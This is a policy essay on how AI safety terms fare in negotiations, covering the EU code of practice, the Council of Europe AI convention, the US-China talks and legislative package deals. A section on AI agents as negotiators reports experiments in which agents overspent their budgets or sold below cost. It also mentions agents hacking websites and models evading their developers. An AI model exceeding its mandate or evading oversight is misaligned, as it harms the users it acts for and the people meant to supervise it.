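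Until August 2026, the AI Office would treat signatories to the EU code of practice that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The signatories have since set up a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to discuss how to apply the code, so a company that helped soften a measure during the drafting can now take part in discussing what that measure means.

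Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also pointed to European companies that had asked the European Commission to pause the Act. According to the Commission, Meta still has to show that it complies with the Act.

Musk's xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. It said it "supports AI safety" (quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*), but called other parts of the code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions over-reach. The company must now show that it complies on transparency and copyright through what the European Commission calls "alternative adequate means".

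xAI accepted the chapter on outside evaluation and refused the rest, which was a good result for supporters of safety terms, since it could have refused that chapter too. Copyright holders did worse. They had spent a year bargaining over a promise that companies' web crawlers would obey a standard file telling them what not to copy, which Marcelin and Apraxine give as an example of a disputed measure. Whatever they conceded to get that promise, they got nothing from xAI in return. The chairs had negotiated one code, but companies could accept it in parts, so anyone who gave something up in one chapter to gain a term in another could have lost that term when a company refused the chapter containing it.

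### How a trade association decides

An association's staff usually draft a position and send it to a committee of members' lobbyists, who ask for changes. Large members have more people to read drafts and often pay higher fees. If members disagree, the staff can soften the wording until nobody objects, stay silent, or take a position that some members dislike and may disown.

CCIA has taken firmer positions on some AI laws than on others. It opposed Connecticut's broad AI bill, SB 5, at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked the governor to veto it, Broadband Breakfast reports. The governor signed it. On the White House's framework for a national AI standard, CCIA's Matt Schruers praised the urgency and warned that an approach "not calibrated for risk" might invite lawsuits. A company that wants no audits and a company that would accept them could both agree with that warning, so a congressional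 negotiator learns little from it about what CCIA's members would trade.

The EU code split the members of CCIA, a trade association. In July 2025, CCIA complained that the final version imposed a disproportionate burden on AI providers. Within about three weeks, its members Amazon and Google had signed the code, while Meta, also a member, had refused. An official who had treated CCIA's complaint as the industry's final answer would have been wrong about Amazon and Google, two of the industry's largest companies.

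An association can make a deal that a member opposes, as CCIA did in 2004. It had backed the European Commission's antitrust case against Microsoft, but gave up its own part in the case after Microsoft agreed to pay it nearly $20 million and join. The Financial Times reported that CCIA's president personally received about half of the money. Nokia's only remedy was to leave the association, which it did in protest.

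The European AI Forum, a European start-up alliance, took a more detailed position during the AI Act talks. It published *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* on October 24, 2023, jointly with three German companies, Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic. The paper rejected Spain's idea of selecting the riskiest models by computing power, because computing power alone does not determine what a model can do. It proposed dividing models by openness. A developer that published its model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have only basic further duties, such as internal testing. Every other developer would need regular tests before release by outside attackers whom the AI Office had vetted, and checks by independent auditors afterwards.

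The exemption is generous, because a developer could claim it while holding back trade secrets. But the proposal for closed models was stricter than what France, Germany and Italy asked for a few weeks later in their joint paper, which proposed replacing legal duties with a code of conduct. Aleph Alpha was one of the companies those governments hoped to protect. Its public position on outside testing went further than its own government's, though it may have asked for something else in private.

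The three companies' names also show a negotiator that each of them publicly accepted this particular text. The alliance's name doesn't show that for its other start-ups, any of which might have first read the text after publication.

### Bill sponsors and the coalition behind them

In California's legislature, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and its "sponsors" are outside groups that propose it and help draft and defend it. Encode AI, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53. A sponsor works with the author's staff and often hears about a proposed amendment before other supporters do.

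Those other supporters mostly send letters. Legislative staff list these groups in the official bill analysis, which helps the author show that a broad coalition wants the bill. But a group that wrote in April supported the April version. If the author drops a provision in September, the group can write again, complain in public or do nothing. Many will do nothing, because they still prefer the bill to no bill and the final vote is days away.

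The decision to take outside audits out of SB 53 was Wiener's. The sponsors could advise him and threaten to withdraw their support. Groups that had backed the bill mainly for its audits had no vote, and neither did the Californians whom all these groups said they were protecting. A sponsor's consent to an amendment still helps an author, because it makes the rest of the coalition less likely to revolt publicly.

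In California, the official proponents of a ballot initiative have more legal power than a sponsor. They may withdraw the initiative before it qualifies for the ballot, even after voters have signed petitions for it. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had collected about 629,000 signatures for an initiative on consumer privacy. He offered to withdraw it if the state enacted a privacy law by the June 28 deadline. The legislature passed one that day, and the governor signed it.

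The initiative would have let consumers sue over any violation, while the new law let them sue only over certain data breaches. Mactaggart could make that concession for everyone who had signed, without asking them, and he got a major law in return. He was a credible negotiator because legislators knew he could remove the threat by withdrawing the initiative, which no coalition of letter-writers could have done.

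### When a statute defines agreement

American agencies sometimes write regulations through a procedure that sets in advance who negotiates and what counts as agreement. Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, an agency may set up a committee if it finds that the rule will significantly affect a limited number of identifiable interests and that people can be found to represent them adequately. The agency publishes a list of those interests and the proposed members, and anyone who feels left out can apply for a seat or nominate someone. The committee normally has at most 25 members, including at least one from the agency.

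Consensus means that every interest represented agrees, unless the committee unanimously chooses another definition. So each member has a veto, which the EU code's participants never had. But this requires a much smaller group. The code's 1,400 participants had no realistic chance of agreeing unanimously, and cutting them to 25 would have forced the AI Office to choose one person to speak for, say, all European copyright holders.

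Even a unanimous committee does not bind the agency, which must still publish the proposal, take public comments and decide for itself. In *USA Group Loan Services v. Riley* (1996), companies that serviced student loans argued that the Education Department had broken an official's promise to follow the committee's consensus. A federal appeals court refused to enforce any such promise, saying that the promise would amount to handing the department's authority to the companies it regulates.

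Supporters expected negotiated rulemaking to save time and prevent lawsuits. Cary Coglianese tested both claims in *Assessing Consensus* (1997), mostly with rules from the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency's negotiated rules took almost as long as its other rules, a little under three years on average. Opponents had challenged six of its 12 negotiated rules in court, compared with about a quarter of its significant rules overall. He argued that negotiation can create new disputes, for instance over who was left out or what the agreement meant.

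Philip Harter, a lawyer whose work helped inspire the procedure, replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000) that Coglianese had measured time from the wrong starting points and counted rules whose talks never produced a real consensus. He also thought many of the lawsuits were minor or were reactions to changes the agency made after the talks. Coglianese defended his figures in a further article. In another response, Jody Freeman and Laura Langbein drew on interviews with participants in eight negotiated and six ordinary rulemakings. Participants in the negotiated rulemakings were more satisfied and reported learning more.

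The dispute is difficult to resolve with only 12 rules. Agencies chose which rules to negotiate, and if they chose the most contentious ones, negotiation could have reduced lawsuits and still left the rate high. Participants' satisfaction is also weak evidence, because people without a seat were not asked whether they were satisfied. But Coglianese's figures rule out the strong claim that litigation mostly disappears once the main interests agree. A safety term agreed through such a process would still have to withstand any challenge in court.

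Parties absent from a negotiation can also challenge its result in another forum. American refiners, ethanol producers, state officials and environmental groups negotiated the outline of US rules on cleaner petrol in 1991. The final rules let domestic refiners use their own past fuel quality as a baseline but gave many foreign refiners a fixed one. Venezuela and Brazil, which had no seat in the talks, won a complaint about the difference at the World Trade Organization in 1996.

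### AI agents as negotiators

Some proxies are now AI agents, software that pursues a goal for its user over many steps with little supervision. Companies already sell agents that can buy, sell and haggle.

In experiments, agents have sometimes exceeded their instructions or given too much away. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a test in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office shop for a month. It repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 at the Wall Street Journal's offices. The staff there were partly trying to trick it, as the other side in a real negotiation might.

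Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), in which language models bargained with each other over consumer products. Some buying agents spent more than the budget they were given, and some selling agents sold below their own cost. A human negotiator who did either would have broken her mandate. Stronger models also got better prices from weaker ones, so a user could lose money by having the weaker agent.

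Microsoft researchers found a different error in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where agents for customers dealt with agents for businesses. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so businesses gained much more from replying quickly than from making a better offer. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

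Contract law determines whether an agent's offer binds its user, even though a program can't be an "agent" in the older legal sense. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed the terms. Under federal law, the agent's action must also be legally attributable to the person being bound. If a user privately tells her agent to spend at most $500 and it agrees to $700, the seller will probably argue that she put the agent to work and should bear the loss, much as the AI developer did when its head of procurement ignored a secret limit.

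Companies have had little success in blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$800. The tribunal relied on negligent misstatement, so the case doesn't settle whether a chatbot's offer makes a contract.

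The best-known judgment on a bad bargain between programs is *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading software sold ether for about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The court held that the trades were binding. The majority decided whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake by looking at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software, because the software would always do the same thing in the same circumstances. A language model is not predictable in this way, and its developer does not know in advance which offers it will make or accept. A court facing the same dispute between two AI agents would have to consider something else, perhaps the instructions each user gave.

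## Who can commit a state in international AI talks?

A government delegation speaks for its whole country, including legislators and companies that may dislike what it agrees to. How far it can commit the country depends largely on the form of the agreement.

### Four forms of commitment

Suppose the American and Chinese presidents want each government to warn the other within 72 hours of learning that an AI agent from its territory has broken into the other's power grid. They could put that promise in a treaty, in an executive agreement (in American usage, a binding agreement made without the Senate's treaty vote) or in a joint declaration. Or they could agree only to a dialogue, in which officials would discuss whether such warnings are a good idea.

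| Form | Who approves it in the US | Who approves it in China | How a later government can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators voting, then the president | Usually the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | By giving notice, often months ahead |
| Executive agreement | The president alone if he already has the legal power; otherwise ordinary majorities in Congress | Usually the State Council, China's cabinet | By giving notice |
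| Joint declaration | The president, or an official acting for him | The leadership, or an official acting for it | By ignoring it |
| Dialogue | The same | The same | By not turning up |

The Vienna Convention treats the first two forms alike, since both bind the state. A declaration normally doesn't, but a document's title doesn't determine whether it is binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that meeting minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, even though Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to conclude one.

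The Senate's two-thirds vote makes a treaty hard to enter, but it does not stop a later president from withdrawing. Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit by members of Congress challenging the move. Executive agreements have proved even less stable. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump left again.

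### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on May 17, 2024. The Council's 46 member states spent two years drafting it with the EU and 11 non-members, including the United States and the Vatican, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention binds the states that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people build and use AI. It sets no computing-power threshold and requires no outside audits.

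The European Commission negotiated for the EU under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Council of the EU authorises such talks and can give the negotiator written directives, as it did in November 2022. It can also appoint a committee of national officials that the negotiator must consult. When the talks end, the Council decides whether to sign. On a subject like this, Parliament then votes yes or no, without amendments, before the Council can ratify. So the Commission could propose terms and concede them provisionally, but it could not sign without the Council's permission. It also had to keep the convention compatible with EU law while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the AI Act.

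The hardest dispute was over whether the convention should cover private companies. The United States, supported by Britain, Canada and Japan, wanted it to cover public bodies and let each country decide whether to include companies. The Commission wanted companies covered. Advocacy groups mostly agreed with the Commission but were absent from much of the drafting. The United States did not want to show its negotiating positions to outsiders, so it insisted that the detailed work take place in a group open only to possible parties to the treaty.

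The compromise is in Article 3. Suppose a company sells a chatbot to a city's welfare office and also to private banks. A state that ratifies the convention must apply it in full to the welfare office, and to the company when it acts on the office's behalf. For the banks' use of the chatbot, the state must "address" the risks, but it can do so by applying the convention's own rules or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must formally declare which it has chosen, and it can amend the declaration at any time. A government could perhaps cite voluntary guidelines as its appropriate measures, and the convention has no court of its own to overrule it.

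The Commission dropped its demand for a uniform duty to regulate companies, and the Americans dropped theirs for a complete opt-out. The Commission's concession made little difference within the EU, where the AI Act covers companies anyway, but it mattered more for people in countries without such a law.

Other exceptions further weaken the convention as a source of frontier AI rules. States need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory training a dangerous model would therefore mostly fall outside the convention until it released the model. The convention also only requires each state to "assess the need" for a ban on AI uses that the state considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule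 of law.

In return, the convention got a wider group of signatories. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the ten that signed on the first day, September 5, 2024. Canada and Japan signed the following February, and Switzerland, Ukraine and North Macedonia have also signed. According to the Macedonian news site Meta.mk, North Macedonia's justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed the freedom to adapt the measures to each country's legal system. That fits the idea that flexibility attracts signatures, though he might also have signed a stricter text.

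None of these signatures makes the convention binding. It takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. By mid-2025 none had ratified it, and North Macedonia planned a legal review before doing so. The Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua reports that the European Parliament has since voted in favour by 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, leaving the final decision to the Council of the EU. The EU's ratification would count towards the five but not towards the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe.

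The American signature probably commits its country least. Biden's administration signed the convention, and Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November 2026 that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump can leave the convention unratified, or announce that the United States will never join, as George W. Bush did in 2002 with the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. The softer clause on companies would stay in the text either way.

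### Two statements from one summit

The US-China agreement of September 2026 is much less formal. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that month, and each government then published its own list of results. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both on AI.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
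| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both sides agreed to use it | Not used |

Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, but China has not explicitly confirmed this, according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that when reporters asked about it, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it "respects their choice of the term", meaning the Americans' choice. Two days later the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

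The name probably doesn't affect the talks, but it is a reason to compare the two governments' accounts of a deal. Here, both lists include a dialogue and a channel, but only the White House reported an agreement on the term.

The governments also disagreed about the dialogue's purpose. Guo called it an "important pathway" for global AI and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

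Neither government defined an "incident", so the term might cover a stolen model, a hacked power grid and a stock market crash, or only one of them. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was unclear what each side would tell the other.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi were due to work out the channel's details at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on November 18 and 19, according to AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump had sounded less willing in September, saying of the American lead, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

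The leaders met for about an hour on November 19. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, China's account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Press accounts of the meeting give no definition of an incident, no office at either end of the channel and no starting date, so the channel's only basis is still the two sentences from September.

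Bessent added the new element in a CNBC interview on November 20. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview he said that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These promises differ, because a ship's defence system that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would break the first but probably not the other two. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, so no text shows which version Xi accepted.

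Trump gave his own account the same week, saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would implement "joint guardrails" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He did not specify any of the guardrails.

Governments can put such understandings in writing when they want to. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. The day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, they and Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration covering nuclear risks and oil supplies, although only Beijing and Moscow had published it when Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* appeared. If the understanding on military AI were a binding agreement, American law would require the government to put it in writing and send it to Congress.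 It looks more like a statement of intent, which either leader could later deny or reinterpret.

### Who sits across the table

Bessent speaks for Washington on AI partly because he already ran the trade talks, although he does not command the armed forces or supervise AI laboratories. On September 20 he and the US trade representative met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for economic negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence at the end. Fudan University points out that the trade teams offer a relatively stable channel, and expects the talks to lean towards trade issues such as export controls.

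When the US and Chinese governments met in Geneva in May 2024, the US sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. An American expert who asked about a testing method might have been talking to a diplomat with no authority over testing.

Presidents can partly solve this by endorsing a deal themselves. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up, a leader's endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". Other parts of a government can keep acting on their own priorities. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese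 customers rent abroad.

### Promises about companies

Suppose Bessent tells He Lifeng that Washington will report any loss of control over an American model within 24 hours, and a San Francisco laboratory then loses control of one. Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, so no federal statute on frontier models would require the company to tell Washington. California's law would give it 15 days to tell the state's emergency office, which has no part in the channel. Unless the company volunteered the information, Bessent might learn of the incident too late to keep a commitment he had made in good faith.

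A treaty would not necessarily fix this. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaties bind the United States internationally, but that its own courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a statute implementing them. The president cannot make them enforceable alone.

A president can sometimes use an existing statute. In 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to order developers to report on training runs above 10^26 operations. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. He could issue a similar order to support the channel, but a company might challenge it in court and the next president could revoke it.

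China's government has more control over its companies and more rules to work with. AFP notes that Beijing has complex rules on how companies use AI, although Trump told CBS News that China had "no guardrails" except that "whatever President Xi says goes". Since late 2025, China has also required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours, but a model that evades its developer in an internal test may not count as such an incident.

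Officials also have to find out what laboratories are doing. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". In October an outside security team, not the Chinese government, reported a "fleet" of AI agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent that were seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division said its review found no evidence of deliberate targeting and that the activity came from tests of other companies' models. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so someone in a third country could run a copy that neither government can shut down.

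The governments may also disagree about whose model caused an incident. Bessent told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, although OpenAI has admitted that its own agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if something similar happened between the two countries, it is unclear how either could assure the other that it was not deliberate. A channel would let them talk, but an American official could give a credible answer only if the company had already told Washington what its agents were doing.

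### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have issued a joint declaration at each of the four AI summits since 2023, and none of these declarations required a legislative vote.

| Summit | What the declaration says about safety | Countries that endorsed it | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
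| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Names specific dangers, such as help with chemical weapons and models that evade human oversight; calls for risk thresholds | 27 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy", among many other aims | About 60 | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI should be secure, trustworthy and robust; lists voluntary initiatives | More than 80 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

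The number of signatures rose as the safety language got vaguer, but the hosts also invited more countries, so weakening the text may not be what won the extra signatures. Britain kept the Bletchley meeting small and got every government there to sign. France invited around a hundred countries and about 60 of them signed, a smaller share than at Bletchley.

Seoul is better evidence for the idea. Its statement was more specific than Bletchley's, and China attended the summit without endorsing the statement. But China did not cite the thresholds as its reason, and it may have had other reasons, such as who the other signatories were.

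The Paris refusals don't fit the idea. Britain said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, which is roughly a complaint that it was too vague. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his Paris speech, but the declaration would have regulated nothing. The Trump administration probably disliked its emphasis on inclusion, sustainability and international governance. A year later the administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was about as weak on safety as the Paris one.

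Biden's government endorsed the Bletchley declaration's warning about catastrophic harm. Trump's government stopped repeating that warning and refused to sign the Paris statement. The United States did not have to withdraw from the Bletchley declaration first, and no other government had legal grounds to object.

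## What happens to safety terms when everyone wants the package to pass?

A government that dislikes one paragraph of a summit declaration has to accept the paragraph or refuse the whole text. Legislators face the same choice when their leaders put several provisions into one bill. A safety term that would never pass alone can pass as part of a package. But if the term threatens the package, everyone who wants the other provisions has a reason to weaken it.

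### Linking issues

Negotiators link issues when they make agreement on one depend on agreement on another. In *Negotiation arithmetic* (1983), James Sebenius pointed out that negotiators can choose which issues to include, though students of bargaining often take the list as given. Adding or removing an issue can create, widen or destroy the range of deals that every side would accept. It can also let a stronger side gain at a weaker side's expense. Adding or removing a party has similar effects. Sebenius cautioned that a new issue may bring unforeseen complications.

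Legislators call this vote trading, or logrolling. A senator from a farming state votes for a harbour she cares little about, and a coastal senator votes for her crop insurance. If the votes fall on different days, whichever senator benefits first can break the promise. Putting both projects in one bill removes that risk. Such trades might also explain why EU governments with a veto seldom use it, even on proposals they like less than the existing law. In *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?*, Thomas König and Dirk Junge looked for opportunities to trade across 48 Commission proposals.

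Negotiators assembling a package often follow the rule that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". The WTO's *The Doha Round in brief* says the rule covers virtually every item in the world trade talks that began in 2001. The rule lets a negotiator make a provisional concession early, because the other side can't keep it if the talks fail. According to *Towards a more balanced approach to WTO negotiations*, governments first used the rule to stop talks from advancing only on subjects that some of them cared about, and later to close the deal that created the World Trade Organization.

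If nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, audits that two sides accept in March can still be traded away in December, when somebody needs one more concession to finish. The rule can also hold up provisions that few people oppose. The Doha Round stalled for years, and in 2013 governments completed an agreement on customs procedures only by separating it from the rest of the round.

Leaders can make a provision harder to reject by attaching it to a bill that Congress can hardly do without. In November 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, wanted to put a ban on state AI regulation into the annual defence bill, and President Trump urged Republicans to do it, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). The tactic works only if opponents can't remove the clause separately. They had removed the moratorium from the tax bill in July,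 and the defence-bill attempt also failed.

### A worked example

Suppose three senators are negotiating a bill and all of them must agree. A wants child-safety rules and outside audits, and dislikes preemption. B wants preemption, would tolerate child-safety rules, and strongly opposes audits. C would like a federal law on any of these subjects. Each senator scores the provisions in points, and failing to reach a deal scores 0 for each of them.

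| Proposal | A | B | C | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption alone | -3 | +4 | +2 | 3 | A refuses |
| Child safety alone | +4 | -1 | +2 | 5 | B refuses |
| Audits alone | +3 | -4 | +2 | 1 | B refuses |
| All three | 4 | -1 | 6 | 9 | B refuses |
| Preemption and child safety | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | Passes |
| Preemption, child safety and half-strength audits | 2.5 | 1 | 5 | 8.5 | Passes |

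None of the three provisions can pass alone. The full package has the highest point total, but B refuses it because B would lose a point. The bill passes if the audits are either dropped or cut to half strength, and the total is half a point higher with half-strength audits. The audits can therefore become law only as part of the package, and only if they are weakened.

B could also accept more than half. The rest of the package is worth 3 points to B and full audits would subtract 4, so B would break even with audits at three-quarters strength. A therefore has to accept a cut from full strength to three-quarters to get a deal. A might have avoided any deeper cut, but A can't see B's scores, and B has a strong incentive to claim that any audit at all would stop the bill from passing.

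Child safety matters here even to people who care only about audits. Preemption plus full-strength audits, roughly the trade in the FRONTIER Act, would leave A and B at 0 each, so neither would have a reason to sign. Weakening the audits would only push A below 0. Adding child safety creates a range of acceptable deals, and insisting on full audits then eliminates it, so the example shows both effects Sebenius described.

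The totals assume that A's points are comparable with B's, and that a half-strength audit has half the value. But an auditor who can't see the model might be worth nothing to A and still cost B's supporters money. The scores also leave out the people a dangerous model might hurt, except as far as the senators care about them.

A bill can also keep the word "audit" but change what the auditor looks for. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026, which combined the same three subjects. The draft would override conflicting state laws, add the Kids Online Safety Act, and require audits of "high-risk" AI systems for discrimination by viewpoint or political affiliation. A negotiator told to secure audits could accept that draft without getting any check on severe risks.

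### What packages did to the European Parliament's demands

The best evidence on how package deals affect the provisions in them comes from the EU, though it predates any law on AI. For her doctoral thesis, *Legislative Package Deals in EU Decision-Making* (2009), Raya Kardasheva examined all 1,465 legislative proposals that the EU completed between May 1999 and April 2007. The European Parliament tried to amend 973 of them, and she identified 2,369 issues that it contested. She counted a proposal as a package deal only if the institutions' records contained written evidence of a negotiated compromise package.

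She found 244 package deals, a quarter of the proposals that Parliament tried to amend and 17 percent of all proposals. About a third traded issues within a single law, and the rest tied several laws together. Packages were more likely when a proposal involved public spending and when the Council was in a hurry. In *Package Deals in EU Legislative Politics* (2013), a later article on the same data, she argued that governments use packages to control costs and avoid delay, while Parliament gets influence over expensive policies.

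Parliament won 64.2 percent of the issues it contested inside packages and 44.8 percent of those outside. It gained most on its own institutional powers, such as the right to monitor new EU bodies, where its success rate was 77.5 percent inside packages and 34.6 percent outside. Fundamental-rights issues, such as privacy, are the closest in the data to safety terms, and Parliament won 79.2 percent of those inside packages and 79.8 percent outside.

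Packages appear to have helped Parliament and left protective terms alone, but part of Parliament's advantage seems to come from the legislative procedure. Co-decision, in which a law needs Parliament's consent, accounted for 72 percent of the package deals. Parliament won 65 percent of all its issues under co-decision, compared with 26 percent under consultation, where the Council only had to ask for its opinion. Kardasheva estimates that Parliament's odds of winning an issue were about 76 percent higher in a package, holding several other factors constant. When she also allowed for the procedure, the advantage fell to about 45 percent.

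The same adjustment makes the figures on fundamental rights less reassuring. Parliament won 83 percent of those issues under co-decision and 70 percent under consultation. Most packages came under co-decision, so Parliament should have done somewhat better on rights inside packages than outside, but it did not. That could be a small sign of erosion, though Kardasheva's statistical test could not distinguish it from chance.

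Her success rates also count a partly met demand as a success. When she separated slight from full success, packages were associated with about 2.5 times the odds of a slight success rather than a failure, and about 1.5 times the odds of a full one. We would expect this from the worked example if packages often get a term passed by weakening it. However, the larger estimate is shaky because only 71 issues ended in a slight success.

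One of her case studies shows how a package can remove a protection that a committee had approved. The Data Retention Directive made telecom companies store records of calls and internet use. In November 2005 Parliament's civil liberties committee voted 33 to 8 for a version that would have required the companies to delete the records within 12 months. The British Presidency of the Council found the rapporteur, Alexander Alvaro, hard to compromise with, so it made a deal with the leaders of Parliament's two largest groups instead. Their text allowed storage for up to 24 months. Parliament adopted it three weeks after the committee's vote, and Alvaro took his name off the report.

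Kardasheva says the Council promised in return to work closely with Parliament on later laws in the same field, but then refused to do so. In *The state of EU law-making now resembles a political ‘Harlem shake’* (2013), she warned that packages are likely to break when the promises come one after another, or when it is unclear who has a mandate to make them. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive in 2014, partly because it set no objective criteria for how long to keep the data.

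Later work also suggests that the kind of package matters. Adam Kirpsza, in *Quid Pro Quo* (2023), found that trades within one law helped member states get what they wanted, while packages across several laws made them less successful. He measured the success of governments, not of protective terms, but his result is still a reason for supporters of audits to prefer a trade within one bill to a promise about the next one.

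Kardasheva also found that Parliament did better when the Council was more impatient, which she judged by whether the Council had started drafting first. Pressure to close a deal therefore doesn't have to weaken safety terms. If the people who want preemption are in more of a hurry, they may have to accept stronger audits to get it.

### Does the pressure erode safety terms?

Many supporters of regulation believe that negotiators sacrifice safety terms to save a package. If they are right, cuts should come late in the talks, without a technical reason, and fall on terms whose opponents can block the deal. The rival explanation is that those terms never had enough votes, and this became obvious only when the talks were ending.

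The cases in this table include terms that survived or became stronger.

| Safety term | What happened | When | Could its opponents stop the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: duties on general-purpose models | Survived as binding law | Under attack in the last month of talks | Only with help from a fourth state |
| EU Omnibus: direct AI rules for machinery | Moved to the machinery law, which must get equivalent rules by August 2028 | Last week of talks | Yes, Parliament could |
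| EU code: outside evaluation before release | Went from "where appropriate" to a requirement with exceptions | Between the first and third drafts | No, but companies could refuse to sign |
| EU code: named systemic risks | Fell from six to four | Between the first and third drafts | No, but companies could refuse to sign |
| California's SB 1047: ban on risky releases | Stayed in the bill, which the governor vetoed | After the legislature's final votes | Yes, the governor could |
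| California's SB 53: outside audits | The author removed them | Shortly before the final votes | The governor could, but had not publicly objected |
| New York's RAISE Act: ban on risky releases | The sponsors gave it up | After the legislature's final votes | Yes, the governor could |
| New York's RAISE Act: 72-hour incident deadline | Survived, but for fewer kinds of incident | After the legislature's final votes | Yes, the governor could |
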